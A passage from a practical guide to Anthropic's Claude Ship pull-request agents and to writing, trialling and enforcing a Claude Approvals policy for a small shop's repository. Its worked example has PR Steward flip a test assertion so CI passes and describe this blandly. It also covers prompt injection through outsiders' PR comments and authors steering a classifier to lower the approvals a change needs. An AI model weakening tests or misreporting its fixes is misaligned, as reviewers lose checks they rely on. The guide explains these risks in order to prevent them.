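4. **Watch.** For up to seven days, Claude works on failing checks, conflicts and review comments. It stops early if someone merges or closes the PR.

The push comes before the review, so colleagues may see a bug that the developer could have caught by running `/code-review` first. Claude can also wrongly dismiss a real bug in step 3, so the findings it decided not to fix are worth reading.

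The developer can add a word or two to the command:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `/ship high` | Works at high effort |
| `/ship 41` | Works on pull request 41 |
| `/ship +my-lint-bot` | Also reads comments from the bot with that name |
| `/ship stop` | Ends the watch |

`/ship` runs in the developer's own Claude Code session, unlike PR Steward. The watch presumably needs that session to stay open, so it isn't well suited to a laptop that will be asleep over the weekend.

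### What `/ship` commits and what it leaves out

The first step of `/ship` can surprise people because it commits pending work as if the developer had run `git add -A`, a Git command that gathers every new, edited and deleted file in the project. Git itself excludes only the files that the team has listed in `.gitignore`. If the developer fixed the delivery threshold but also has a half-finished checkout redesign and a file of private notes in the same folder, all of it goes into the pull request. Osmani advises running `git status` first to list the pending changes.

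Claude Code adds some exceptions of its own:

- `/ship` doesn't commit files whose names look like secrets, such as passwords or access keys.
- It doesn't commit files that set rules, including `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and anything in the `.claude/` or `.github/` folders.
- In a public repository, it commits nothing for the developer.

The first exception is based on the file's name, so it wouldn't catch an access key that the developer had pasted into `delivery.py` to try something out. The key could then reach GitHub before the review in step 3 begins. Deleting it in a later commit would still leave it in the history, so she would have to cancel the key and get a new one.

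The second exception covers the files that control how Claude reviews and where it may approve, so `/ship` can't add a looser approval policy to a PR about delivery charges. The exception can also make automated tests fail for no visible reason. Tests on GitHub often get their instructions from a file in `.github/`, and if the developer's change needs a new version of that file, `/ship` opens the PR without it. She has to commit such files herself beforehand.

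In a public repository, `/ship` leaves committing to the developer, probably because anyone can read a branch as soon as someone pushes it. She has to commit her work before `/ship` can open a PR. If the PR already exists, `/ship` works on it without her uncommitted changes, which she might wrongly assume are included.

### Whose comments Claude reads

By default, `/ship` reads comments only from the developer who ran it, people with write access to the repository and the Claude GitHub App. Anyone can comment on a PR in a public repository, so without this limit a stranger could ask Claude to add a harmful line, and Claude might push it under the developer's name.

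The limit also means that `/ship` ignores most bots. If the shop uses a security scanner that posts its warnings as comments, Claude won't act on them until the developer adds the scanner with `+` and its name. Even then, Osmani explains, Claude treats the bot's comment as a claim to check against the code. That gives some protection if the scanner is wrong or repeats text that an outsider wrote.

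### When to use `/steward`

`/steward` manages a pull request that the developer has already opened. It is useful when a developer opened the PR by hand and wants help with the comments, or when a reviewer replies on the eighth day, after `/ship` has stopped monitoring the PR. `/ship` also accepts an existing PR, so the two commands overlap.

`/steward` is a command that a developer runs in her own session. It is easy to confuse with `@claude steward`, a comment that starts the team's cloud agent.

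| | `/ship` | `/steward` | PR Steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Pending work or an open PR | An open PR | An open PR |
| Where it runs | The developer's session | The developer's session | Anthropic's cloud, by default |
| Needs an administrator | No | No | Yes |

### A failing test and a disputed fix

In the pull request that makes `cart_total` return cents, the developer takes Code Review's advice and changes the free-delivery threshold from 60 to 6000. She pushes the change and goes to lunch. The test that checks whether a $60 order gets free delivery then fails, because its stand-in for `cart_total` still returns 60, which now means 60 cents.

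PR Steward notices the failed check and pushes this fix:

```diff
  def test_free_delivery_at_60_dollars():
      set_cart_total(60)
-     assert delivery_is_free()
+     assert not delivery_is_free()
```

An `assert` line makes the test fail unless the statement after it is true. The edited test passes, and its statement is correct, because a 60-cent order shouldn't get free delivery. But now no test checks a $60 order. If someone later typed 60000 instead of 6000, customers would have to spend $600 to get free delivery, and every check would still pass.

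PR Steward's comment reports that it updated the delivery test to match the new threshold. That sounds harmless, but a colleague opens the diff and disagrees. She comments, "`@claude` This test has to check a $60 order. Restore the last line and set the total to 6000." PR Steward pushes a second fix, and the test now differs from the original in only one line:

```diff
  def test_free_delivery_at_60_dollars():
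-     set_cart_total(60)
+     set_cart_total(6000)
      assert delivery_is_free()
```

This version would catch the typing mistake. It would also catch the bug from the start of this report, because it fails if anyone changes "at least" back to "greater than".

The colleague might not have needed to write `@claude`, since PR Steward also acts on ordinary review comments. If the developer disagrees with her colleague, she should comment `@claude stop` while they settle it. Otherwise the agent may push a change that only one of them wants.

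### Checking that a fix solves the problem

A failing check can start passing because the code improved or because the test became weaker, and GitHub shows the same green mark in both cases. A reviewer can usually tell which happened by reading the diff.

| What the diff shows | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| A test expects a different result | Claude changed the test to match a bug |
| A test is gone, or CI now skips it | Nothing checks that behavior any more |
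| A test accepts a wider range of answers | "Delivery costs $5" has become "delivery costs something" |
| The program treats one particular input differently | The code works for the test but not for customers |
| The program catches an error and carries on | The failure still happens, but nobody sees it |

None of these proves that a fix is bad. In the first delivery example, the old test was out of date, and correcting it was right. To judge the edit, the author has to know what the shop promises its customers, which Claude may not be able to work out from the code.

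If the author isn't sure whether a test works, she can break the program on purpose and run the test again. If she changes the threshold from 6000 to 60000 and PR Steward's first version of the delivery test still passes, the test doesn't check the threshold. She then puts the right number back.

Merge conflicts need a different check. After Claude resolves one, the author should look in the PR's diff for each change she meant to make, because a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one. In the earlier conflict over the delivery threshold, the correct resolution combined the developer's "at least" with her colleague's 60. If Claude keeps only the colleague's version, the developer's fix disappears from the diff, because that line now matches the main version of the code.

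Claude can also get fixes for review comments wrong. It may follow a comment literally and miss its point, or change working code because Code Review raised a false alarm. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security holes, so a second review that finds no problems doesn't prove the fix is correct.

A team can lower the risk by adding a rule to `CLAUDE.md`:

```markdown
Never delete, skip or loosen a test just to make CI pass. If a test
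looks out of date, explain why and ask before changing it.
```

The rule should apply to `/ship` and `/steward` too, though Claude may not always follow it. The team can also write an approval policy that requires a person to approve changes to tests. The policy can't use CI results, so Anthropic tells teams to keep CI as a separate required check.

On the Claude Code team, whoever merges a change has final responsibility for it. Wang quotes the rule as "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. A developer who returns to a green pull request should therefore read every commit Claude added while she was away, starting with the ones that touch tests.

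## Writing a policy for who must approve a change

PR Steward can get every check on a pull request to pass, but somebody still has to approve the change. With Claude Approvals, the third agent, a team specifies in `.claude/approvals.yml` who must approve which changes and where Claude may give that approval.

Most teams have never written a policy for who must approve a change, according to the blogger Daine Mawer in *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (2026). They rely only on a GitHub setting that requires one approval for every change, whether it corrects a comma in the help pages or rewrites the refund code.

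### A one-rule policy, key by key

The file uses YAML, a plain text format made of keys and values. Indentation shows which lines belong together, and a dash starts each item in a list. This policy, adapted from an example in Anthropic's documentation, has a single rule:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Two people stand behind every change."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
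    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The first two lines apply to the whole file. `version` gives the version of the file format. `mode` determines whether Claude Approvals only reports what the policy would decide (`observe`) or applies the decision (`enforce`). If `mode` is left out, it defaults to `enforce`, as ryanvale (2026) warns in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post on a Taiwanese developer forum.

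`rules` is a list, and each rule begins with a dash. The `purpose` field is for explaining to colleagues why the rule exists, which will help anyone who later wants to loosen it. `paths` lists the files that the rule covers. `**` alone matches every file, and `docs/**` matches everything in the `docs` folder and its subfolders.

The `verdict` has two parts. One is `seats`, the number of people the change needs. The other, `claude`, can have any of these values:

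| Value | What it means | Where the shop might use it |
|---|---|---|
| `approves` | Claude may post an approving review | Help pages |
| `comments` | Claude may comment but not approve | The checkout |
| `blocks` | Claude blocks the change | Old invoices that nobody should edit |

If a policy covers every file in a pull request, automatic Code Review usually stops for that PR, even in observe mode. Listing `claude/code_review` under `advisory` keeps the automatic reviews, and the team's existing Code Review settings determine when they run. A team that copies only the `paths` and `verdict` lines could end up with fewer reviews than it had before it wrote a policy.

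The example leaves out two keys. One of them, `if`, adds a condition, so that a rule applies only to some of the changes in its folders. A team can use it to let Claude approve only when Code Review has passed. This can cost more than the `advisory` line because, according to ryanvale, a condition that uses Code Review may start a paid review when the PR opens and again after every push. A team that chose one review per PR to save money could then pay for several.

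Mawer describes the other key, `override`, as another place for a condition. Its name suggests that it makes exceptions to other rules, so a team should look it up in Anthropic's policy reference before using it.

### Who can fill a seat

Only people can fill a seat, so Claude can't. If the person who opens a pull request has write access, Claude Approvals counts them toward `seats` automatically, without requiring them to approve anything. In that case, `seats: 1` doesn't require anyone else, and `seats: 2` requires one colleague.

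In Claude Approvals, a pull request's author alone can meet a requirement of one approval. The number is easy to misread because GitHub doesn't let developers approve their own pull requests. A GitHub branch protection rule that requires one approval therefore always involves a second party, though it may be a bot.

The table shows how many people still have to approve a PR after its author opens it.

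| Author | `seats: 0` | `seats: 1` | `seats: 2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with write access | None | None | One |
| Outside contributor without write access | None | One | Two |
| Bot | None | One | Two |

Anthropic's documentation confirms the first row's entries for one and two seats. It also warns that with `seats: 0`, a bot's pull request can merge without a person looking at it. The other entries follow from the rule that the automatic seat belongs to a person with write access.

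Counting the author makes sense if she wrote the change or at least read it. But `/ship` opens pull requests under the developer's name, so she would presumably count even if Claude wrote all the code and she only skimmed it.

A team that wants a second person can exclude the author. KIberblick gives the syntax, shown here inside a verdict:

```yaml
verdict:
  claude: comments
  seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
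```

`count` is the number of people, and `from` describes who qualifies. The exclamation mark means "except", so this rule requires one person who isn't an author of the pull request. "Authors" is plural, so a colleague who has pushed commits to the same branch may not qualify. This is worth checking before a small team relies on the rule, since the only colleague who knows the billing code may also have helped write the change.

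### How Claude Approvals evaluates a pull request

For each pull request, Claude Approvals goes through these steps:

1. It reads the policy on the default branch.
2. It finds the rules that apply to the change.
3. It takes the strictest verdict among them.
4. It counts how many of the required people the PR already has.

Claude then adds a check named "Claude Approvals" to the PR, with a title such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)", and posts a comment with the reasons. If every rule that applies has `claude: approves`, Claude can also post an approving review as `claude[bot]`.

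Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a developer can't loosen the rules for a pull request by editing the policy in that same pull request. She has to merge the new policy first, under the old policy's rules. Whatever the rules are, a person must approve any change to a policy file or to a few other files, including CODEOWNERS, the `REVIEW.md` in the top folder and the files that define a team's classifiers. That person may be the author, at least in observe mode.

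If a PR would break the policy file, the check on that PR fails. If a broken policy reaches the default branch anyway, the check fails until someone repairs the policy. If the repository requires the check, one misplaced bracket could hold up the whole team's work.

Step 3 most affects how a team should write its rules. A verdict with two seats is stricter than one with a single seat, and `comments` is stricter than `approves`. The order of the rules in the file shouldn't matter, because Claude Approvals compares all the rules that apply.

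Some pairs of verdicts are harder to rank because each is stricter in one way. For example, one rule might let Claude approve but require two people, while another requires one person but doesn't let Claude approve. If both rules apply, Claude can't approve, because it needs permission from every rule that applies, but a colleague reading the file may not be sure how many people the change needs. It is simpler to write verdicts so that one that is stricter in one part is never looser in the other.

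KIberblick reports that Claude also doesn't approve files that no rule covers. A pull request that corrects ten help pages and one settings file missing from the policy would therefore probably need a person's approval, even if the policy lets Claude approve help pages.

### What a condition can read

A condition in a rule can use two kinds of information: facts about the pull request and answers from a classifier.

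GitHub already has the facts, so nobody has to judge them. They include the number of changed lines (`pr/diff_lines`), who wrote the change (`pr/authors`) and which branch it would merge into (`pr/base`). The shop could use the line count to require a second person for very large changes, or use the author to treat a bot's changes differently from an employee's.

A classifier's answer comes from a model that reads the change. Code Review supplies one such answer, which a rule can check with `claude/code_review = pass`. The shop could add its own classifier with the question "Could this change alter what a customer pays?"

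That question would be useful for the free-delivery threshold. If a developer changes the threshold from 6000 to 60000, the PR has one changed line and the file isn't in the billing folder, so a rule about large changes or billing files wouldn't apply. But a model that reads the line could work out that many customers would have to pay for delivery. A developer who renames a folder, however, may change 3,000 lines without affecting anyone, and a rule based on size would unnecessarily require a second person.

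| | Facts | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Example | More than 500 changed lines | "Could this change alter what a customer pays?" |
| Same answer every time | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Can take meaning into account | No | Yes |
| Extra model charge | No | Yes, even in observe mode |
| How an author could influence it | Split a large change into several small PRs | Describe a risky change as routine |

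The last row matters when a condition reduces the number of people required. According to Mawer, Anthropic warns that an author's text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so lower the approval a pull request needs. It recommends that teams use a rule without a classifier to require a person on important paths. Since the strictest verdict applies, a classifier's wrong answer can't remove that requirement.

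Rules based on the target branch need care because, as ryanvale notes, a PR into any branch other than the default one usually doesn't get a Claude Approvals check. If the shop keeps a separate `release` branch and wants two people to approve every change to it, it should first open a trial PR to see whether the check appears there.

A condition can't use CI results, so Claude Approvals may report that a pull request has all the approvals it needs while tests are failing. If the shop marked only the Claude Approvals check as required, a developer could merge the broken code.

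### A policy for the shop

The shop keeps its help pages in `docs` and its program in `src`, with the code that charges and refunds customers in `src/billing`. It wants Claude to approve changes to the help pages and a colleague to look at changes to the program. It also wants two people to vouch for any change to the billing code, even if someone later relaxes the GitHub settings.

```yaml
version: 1
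mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude can approve help pages."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "People approve changes to the program."
    paths: ["src/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "Changes to billing take two people."
    paths: ["src/billing/**"]
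    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

In GitHub, the shop also has a branch protection rule that requires one approving review, and CI and the Claude Approvals check are both required checks.

The rules for help pages and for the program both have `seats: 1`, which the author can fill alone. GitHub also requires one approving review, which Claude can supply for a help page but a colleague has to supply for the program.

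If the shop removed the GitHub requirement, a developer could merge a change to ordinary source code without a colleague's approval. The rule's `purpose` describes such changes as approved by people, but it is a note that doesn't affect the verdict. To require a colleague's approval through the policy itself, the shop would have to exclude the author from the seat.

The rules for the program and for billing overlap because `src/billing` is inside `src`. A change to the refund code matches both rules, and the stricter one applies.

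### Three pull requests under the policy

The following examples assume that the shop has tested the policy and changed `mode` to `enforce`.

An employee on the support team, who has write access, notices that a help page still lists $50 as the minimum order for free delivery. She opens a pull request to change it to $60. Only the rule for `docs` applies, and she fills its one seat herself. Claude posts an approving review, which counts as the approval GitHub requires. Once CI passes, she can merge.

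No colleague has read the page. If she had typed $600 by mistake, Code Review might have caught the error, but Claude could still have approved the page. This is because `advisory` doesn't make approval depend on the review's result. A rule with `claude: approves` also doesn't start a review by itself. For a help page, the shop may accept that risk. Otherwise it can add a condition that lets Claude approve only when Code Review has passed.

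A developer then opens a pull request that changes how the shop calculates refunds and updates the help page about them. All three rules apply:

| Changed file | Rule that applies | Claude | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/refunds.md` | Help pages | Approves | 1 |
| `src/billing/refunds.py` | Program | Comments | 1 |
| `src/billing/refunds.py` | Billing | Comments | 2 |
| Whole pull request | Strictest verdict | Comments | 2 |

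The developer fills one of the two seats, so the check shows that the PR is waiting for a person to fill the other. Claude doesn't approve anything, even the help page, because an approving review on GitHub covers the whole pull request. A colleague's approval fills the second seat and satisfies GitHub's requirement.

The developer could put the help page in a separate pull request, which Claude could approve right away, but customers might then read about the new refunds before the shop offers them. A colleague who sees the code and the page together is also more likely to notice if they don't match.

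The last pull request comes from a bot that translates the help pages into German. It updates the German page about delivery, so again only the rule for `docs` applies. That rule requires one person, and neither the bot nor Claude's approval counts, so somebody at the shop has to approve the translation. If an employee with write access had written it, no other person would have had to approve it.

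This result is sensible, because nobody has looked at the page yet. However, Claude's review may already have met GitHub's requirement for one approval, which would leave the Claude Approvals check as the only thing blocking the translation. If the shop hadn't marked that check as required, the bot's change could merge without a person's approval.

The shop may find it tedious to approve translations and consider `seats: 0`. That would remove the seat for every change to the help pages, not just translations. The shop could use a condition on `pr/authors` to write a rule for this bot alone, but the one seat from the general `docs` rule would remain as long as that rule also applied.

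### Why a lenient rule doesn't relax a strict one

The last problem comes up for any team that starts with a rule for every file, as in Anthropic's example, and then tries to add exceptions. Suppose the shop had begun with two people for everything and later decided to let Claude approve help pages:

```yaml
rules:
  - purpose: "Two people stand behind every change."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }

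  - purpose: "Claude can approve help pages."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
```

The second rule has no effect because a help page matches both rules and the first is stricter. The page still needs approval from two people, and Claude still can't approve it. The file looks right to anyone who reads it as a general rule followed by an exception.

Lowering the first rule to one seat doesn't solve the problem, because `claude: comments` would still stop Claude from approving. The shop could change that to `approves` as well, but then Claude could approve every file that the team had forgotten to list. These are the options, assuming the rule for `docs` stays as it is:

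| Verdict for `**` | A help page | A file that no other rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| `comments`, 2 seats | Two people, no approval from Claude | Two people, no approval from Claude |
| `comments`, 1 seat | One person, no approval from Claude | One person, no approval from Claude |
| `approves`, 1 seat | One person, and Claude may approve | One person, and Claude may approve |
| No rule for `**` | One person, and Claude may approve | No approval from Claude |

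The shop's policy uses the last option, so it lists folders and has no rule that covers every file. If a developer adds a new folder, Claude won't approve changes to it until somebody writes a rule that allows it. The drawback is that the policy doesn't set a number of seats for the new folder either. If the folder contains payment code, only GitHub's requirement for one approval protects it, so the team should update the policy whenever it adds an important folder.

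Stricter exceptions are easy to make, because adding a stricter rule always works. For example, the shop can set one seat for the whole program and two for billing. A policy therefore works best when it gives each broad area the most lenient verdict the team would accept anywhere in it and adds stricter rules for the parts that need them.

`override` may offer another way. Mawer describes a starter policy from Anthropic that lowers the number of seats for a change to one and lets Claude approve it whenever Code Review passes. An ordinary second rule couldn't lower the number, so `override` may be what does. If so, it deserves more attention than any other line when the policy is reviewed, because it can cancel a requirement that the rest of the file seems to guarantee.

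### How the file differs from CODEOWNERS

Developers who have used a CODEOWNERS file are especially likely to write an exception that doesn't work. When several lines in CODEOWNERS match the same file, GitHub uses the last one, so people usually put a general line at the top and exceptions below. If they copy that order into `.claude/approvals.yml`, the two-person policy applies to every help page.

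| | CODEOWNERS | `.claude/approvals.yml` |
|---|---|---|
| What it can consider | Where the file is | Where the file is, facts about the PR and classifiers' answers |
| Who has to approve | A particular person or team | A number of people, with the option of excluding authors |
| If several entries match | The last one applies | The strictest one applies |
| Claude's approval | Not part of the file | Allowed where every matching rule permits it |
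| What makes it binding | A branch protection rule that requires code owners | Marking the Claude Approvals check as required |

Anthropic's description of the policy as a smarter CODEOWNERS file fits the first row best. The second row shows something that CODEOWNERS does better. `seats: 2` in the billing rule accepts any two people, so a developer who changes the refund code could ask a colleague from the design team to approve it. This would satisfy the policy, but the shop would gain little from the second person's approval.

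A team therefore has good reason to keep both files. Osmani explains that what can merge depends on the branch protection rules and, if the team adopts one, the policy file, so adding a policy doesn't remove the requirements already in GitHub. The shop can assign `src/billing` to the payments team in CODEOWNERS and have GitHub require a code owner's approval. When a member of that team approves the refund change, that approval also fills the second seat.

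## Testing an approval policy and putting it into force

A policy can look right and still have the wrong effect, as the shop's exception for help pages did. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe mode, where Claude Approvals posts its decision on each pull request but approves nothing. According to the product page, teams should enforce the policy once those decisions match the reviewers' own, and then require the check in GitHub.

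### Turning Claude Approvals on

Once an organization meets the prerequisites, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn on Claude Approvals. No earlier policy applies to the first policy file, so only GitHub's rules determine who must approve it.

The technology site KBY Technologies, in *Anthropic's Claude Ship Can Now Approve Pull Requests* (2026), advises teams to treat the policy as security-sensitive and have a code owner review it. The shop can do this before it writes a policy, with one line in its CODEOWNERS file:

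```
/.claude/ @example-shop/leads
```

This works only if the branch protection rules require a code owner's approval. The policy should include the line `mode: observe`, because a policy without a mode takes effect immediately.

If an Owner turns off Claude Approvals for the whole organization, it stays off even when someone merges another policy file, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Reading the check

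Suppose a developer at the shop changes the refund code while the policy is in observe mode. The check on her pull request might be titled "(observe mode) Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". The developer is the one person counted so far. The "(observe mode)" prefix means that Claude Approvals wasn't enforcing the policy when the check ran.

In observe mode the check usually ends with a neutral result, which GitHub counts as passing. A developer who meets GitHub's own requirements can then merge, even if the check's title still shows that someone's approval is missing.

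A neutral result from Claude Approvals shows only that the agent compared the pull request with the policy, not that a person or model has reviewed the code. To find out whether Claude reviewed a change, a developer has to open the Code Review check and see whether it covers the latest commit.

Observe mode can also produce results that aren't neutral, according to ryanvale, who summarizes Anthropic's documentation:

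| What appears on the pull request | What it means |
|---|---|
| The check waits for a person on a change to a policy or classifier file | One person has to approve, who may be the author |
| The check fails on a change to one of those files | The change would break the file |
| The check fails on unrelated pull requests | The policy on the default branch is broken |
| The title is "Withheld" | Claude Approvals is holding back a passing result, and the check's summary gives the reason |
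| There is no check | The pull request probably targets another branch |

### Keeping automatic reviews running

Even in observe mode, a policy that covers every file in a pull request normally stops automatic Code Review of that pull request. The policy doesn't stop the review if a matching rule names `claude/code_review`, as the `advisory` lines in the shop's policy do.

If the shop had left the `advisory` line out of its rule for `src`, the developer who switched `cart_total` from dollars to cents would have opened her pull request without getting an automatic review. No comment would have warned her about free delivery. She could still have requested a review by hand, but only if she had noticed that the automatic one was missing.

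It isn't obvious which files a policy covers. ryanvale notes that a policy file's location matters as well as its rules, and that a repository can have more than one policy. A policy in the top folder might therefore stop reviews for a folder that none of its rules mention. The shop can check by opening a small pull request that changes a file in such a folder. If no review starts, it can add a rule that covers the folder, has a `verdict` and names Code Review.

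Anthropic may bill for the policy's classifiers and reviews during the trial too, and a spending limit on PR Steward doesn't cap that cost. The shop's policy has no classifiers of its own, so most of the extra cost would probably come from reviews.

### Setting up a trial

The trial should cover one repository and change nothing else. People keep approving changes as before, CI stays required, and nobody gets new permission to merge. Before merging the policy, the team writes down when Code Review runs, which checks GitHub requires and how many approvals a change needs. Without that record, the team can't tell later whether the policy changed anything.

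ryanvale proposes starting with a few test pull requests, including one ordinary change and one change to the policy or a classifier. Each should have a written prediction of which rule applies, whether a review should start and what the check should show. If folders in the repository have different rules, one test should change files in more than one of them. ryanvale hadn't yet tried this plan, but it would catch a missing review on the first day.

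The shop should also test changes that are too rare to turn up in a few weeks. Mawer ran Anthropic's permissive starter policy against a real repository and reports that almost every change to an agent's instructions, a dependency (outside code a program relies on) or a CI workflow could merge without anyone but its author looking at it. A team that adapts that policy should open one pull request of each kind and see who would have to approve it.

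The main part of the trial is a log of ordinary pull requests. KBY Technologies, which hadn't tested the product, suggests comparing Claude's decisions with the reviewers' for a few weeks. For each pull request, the shop could record:

- the version of the policy, the commit Claude Approvals evaluated and the files that changed
- whether Claude would have approved, and how many more people the policy wanted
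- what the reviewer asked the author to fix
- whether the reviewer thinks the first version could have merged with nobody but its author reading it

The shop needs the last item because reviewers eventually approve most pull requests. If it compared only final approvals, a policy that let Claude approve everything would seem to match the reviewers' decisions nearly every time.

Claude's decision on the first version of a pull request also matters, because a human reviewer may have caught mistakes that are gone from later versions. Suppose an employee types $600 instead of $60 on a help page, a colleague notices, and the employee corrects it. Claude would have approved both versions. A log of only the corrected version would show that Claude and the colleague agreed, but if the policy had been in force, the wrong price could have reached customers before anyone noticed.

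Claude's comment can also influence the reviewer, because it appears on the pull request during the trial. A reviewer who reads that Claude would approve may look less carefully, which would hide the disagreements the trial is meant to find. Reviewers should answer before they read the comment. The shop could also ask another developer to judge 20 of the changes from the diff alone.

Administrators can merge a pull request without an approving review, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Pull requests merged this way don't belong in the comparison because they have no reviewer's opinion to compare.

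### Deciding whether to enforce

Suppose the shop logs 200 pull requests in four weeks. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Reviewer: the author was enough | Reviewer: it needed another person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude would have approved | 56 | 4 |
| Another person would have had to approve | 30 | 110 |

The policy and the reviewers agreed on 166 of the 200 cases, or 83%. That percentage is of little use because it counts two very different mistakes equally. In 30 cases the policy was too strict, and a colleague spent a few minutes on a change that didn't need it. In 4 cases it was too lenient, and a change that needed a second reader would have gone without one.

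If a colleague takes five minutes to approve a help page, letting Claude approve all 60 would save five hours, or $500 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. The four mistakes would cancel that saving if they cost an average of $125 each. A wrong price could easily cost more than that if customers can hold the shop to it.

The shop should then read the four pull requests. If all of them changed pages that state prices, the shop can move those pages to their own folder and add a stricter rule for it. It can work out by hand what the new policy would have decided about the same 200 changes, since rules based on paths always produce the same result. But the shop wrote the new rule to fit those changes, so it needs a couple more weeks of new changes to test it.

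Other results would call for other decisions:

| Invented result | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Claude would have approved 60, and reviewers objected to none | Enforce the policy |
| Reviewers objected to 4 of the 60, all about prices | Add a stricter rule and keep observing |
| Reviewers objected to 12 of the 60, with no common cause | Stop: change `approves` to `comments` for help pages |
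| Claude would have approved only 5, and reviewers objected to none | Let Claude approve one more low-risk folder and keep observing, or give up on Claude's approvals |

Even the best of these results, 60 approvals without a mistake, is weaker evidence than it looks. If one in 20 of Claude's approvals were a mistake, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So a trial without mistakes makes a rate much above one in 20 unlikely, but it can't rule out one in 50. The shop would need about 300 approvals without a mistake, or five months at this pace, to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100. Four weeks may be enough for help pages, but not for code that charges customers.

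The shop's rule lets Claude approve any help page regardless of its content, so the trial log shows whether help pages are safe to leave to their authors, a narrower question than whether Claude's judgment is sound. If the shop also requires Code Review to pass, the log also shows whether those reviews catch what colleagues would have caught.

If reviewers skim, a policy can match their decisions and still accept bad changes. The shop should therefore check whether it later reverted any of the changes in the log, including those that the reviewer and Claude would both have let through.

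### Making the check required

To enforce the policy, someone opens a pull request that changes `mode: observe` to `mode: enforce`. The people who ran the trial should review this one-word change because it lets Claude start approving pull requests. Pull requests that are already open may still show an "(observe mode)" title from an earlier run.

A repository administrator then has to add "Claude Approvals" to the required checks for the default branch in GitHub. CI stays on the list as a separate check. The developer who turned on Claude Approvals may not have permission to change this list, which makes the step easy to forget.

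If nobody makes the check a requirement for merging, Claude can approve the shop's changes but the check can't block them. Suppose a bot proposes a new version of the payment library in `src/billing`. The policy requires two people, and the bot doesn't count as one. A colleague approves, which meets GitHub's requirement. The check still reads "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)", but anyone with permission to merge can merge the change.

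A team that follows Anthropic's order, enforcing the policy first and then requiring the check, leaves such a gap between the two steps. The shop can avoid it by requiring the check shortly before changing the mode, because a neutral result in observe mode normally doesn't block merging. It shouldn't do this weeks ahead, because a broken policy would then hold up everyone's work during the trial.

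In a last test, which takes a few minutes, a developer opens a harmless pull request in `src/billing`, such as one that corrects a comment, and confirms that the Claude Approvals check itself blocks the merge. GitHub also requires a colleague's approval for this change, so a disabled merge button alone doesn't prove that the check is required.

After that, the shop could have a colleague read one in ten of the changes Claude approves. A trial in observe mode can't show whether people will write less carefully, or divide their work differently, once they know that no colleague will look. KBY Technologies also recommends recording who approved the policy and logging each approval, so that someone can trace a bad change to the rule that let it through.

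### Going back

If the policy causes problems, the shop can return it to observe mode, which stops Claude from approving but doesn't stop the charges. The shop has to merge that change like any other policy edit, with a person's approval. In an emergency, the Owner's switch may be faster, though it affects every repository in the organization.

ryanvale advises using Anthropic's procedure for turning the agent off and not improvising by deleting the policy file. Afterward, someone should check that automatic reviews have resumed and remove "Claude Approvals" from the required checks. GitHub keeps waiting for a required check that never reports a result, so a leftover requirement could prevent everyone from merging.

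## How a change can merge without a second person seeing it

A team can enforce its policy, make the check required and still merge changes that only their author has read. Sometimes the team intends this, as with the shop's help pages. It is a problem when everyone assumes a colleague reads each change but no setting requires it.

Merges like this are already common on public GitHub. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, found that no human had reviewed 54.5% of a sample of 268 merged pull requests written by agents. The sample came from repositories that belong to an organization or have at least 10 stars. It is small, and it doesn't show whether the person who started the agent read the code.

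### Auditing the settings

Anthropic lists several ways a change can merge with Claude Approvals without a second person seeing it. Some of these gaps appear only when a team's policy file and its GitHub rules are combined, so the team needs to check the two together.

| Gap | Setting that causes it | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can't block a merge | The Claude Approvals check isn't required, or the policy is in observe mode | Require the check and enforce the policy |
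| The author fills the only seat | `seats: 1` | Exclude authors from the seat, or use `seats: 2` |
| A bot's change needs nobody | `seats: 0` | `seats: 1`, because a bot can't fill a seat |
| GitHub counts Claude's approval as the one it requires | A branch rule that requires one approval from anyone | Require approval from a code owner or from a team of people |
| Claude approves a change that nothing has reviewed | `claude: approves` with no condition | Let Claude approve only if Code Review passes |

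An employee's change needs approval from one colleague whether the team sets `seats: 2` or excludes the author. Bots and outside contributors don't fill a seat, so two people have to approve their changes under `seats: 2`, but only one does if the author is excluded. A team that only wants somebody else to look should therefore exclude the author.

`seats: 0` is rarely worth using. It makes no difference for an employee with write access, because she would automatically fill a single seat on her own change. It matters only for bots and outside contributors, whose changes no one on the team may have read.

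The GitHub gap is easy to miss because the branch rule looks the same before and after Claude starts approving. *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (ryanvale, 2026) describes the same problem with Copilot. In a repository with two engineers, one required approval meant that the other engineer had looked at the change. Once an AI's approval counts, GitHub shows the same green mark even if the other engineer hasn't looked.

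Requiring two approvals instead of one helps only if no bot besides Claude approves. If the team has also let Copilot approve, the two bots could meet the requirement between them. This is uncertain because GitHub's help page on required reviews says that Copilot's reviews don't count toward merging, while its September announcement says that Copilot's approvals can. A trial pull request would show whether they count in a particular repository.

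It is safer to specify who must approve. One way to do this without requiring a code owner's review is a GitHub ruleset, a newer alternative to classic branch protection. Charlie Labs' *Repo safety*, the documentation for a coding agent, recommends a ruleset that requires one approval from a team made up of people. Classic branch protection can't directly require approval from a particular team, so a repository that still uses it needs CODEOWNERS. A ruleset for the whole branch would also stop Claude from approving changes to help pages on its own. With CODEOWNERS, the shop can leave `docs` without an owner and require a person's approval only where it wants it.

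Requiring Code Review to pass closes the last gap in the table. It ensures that a model has looked for bugs before Claude approves, but it doesn't require a second person to see the change.

### Approvals that only look like a colleague's

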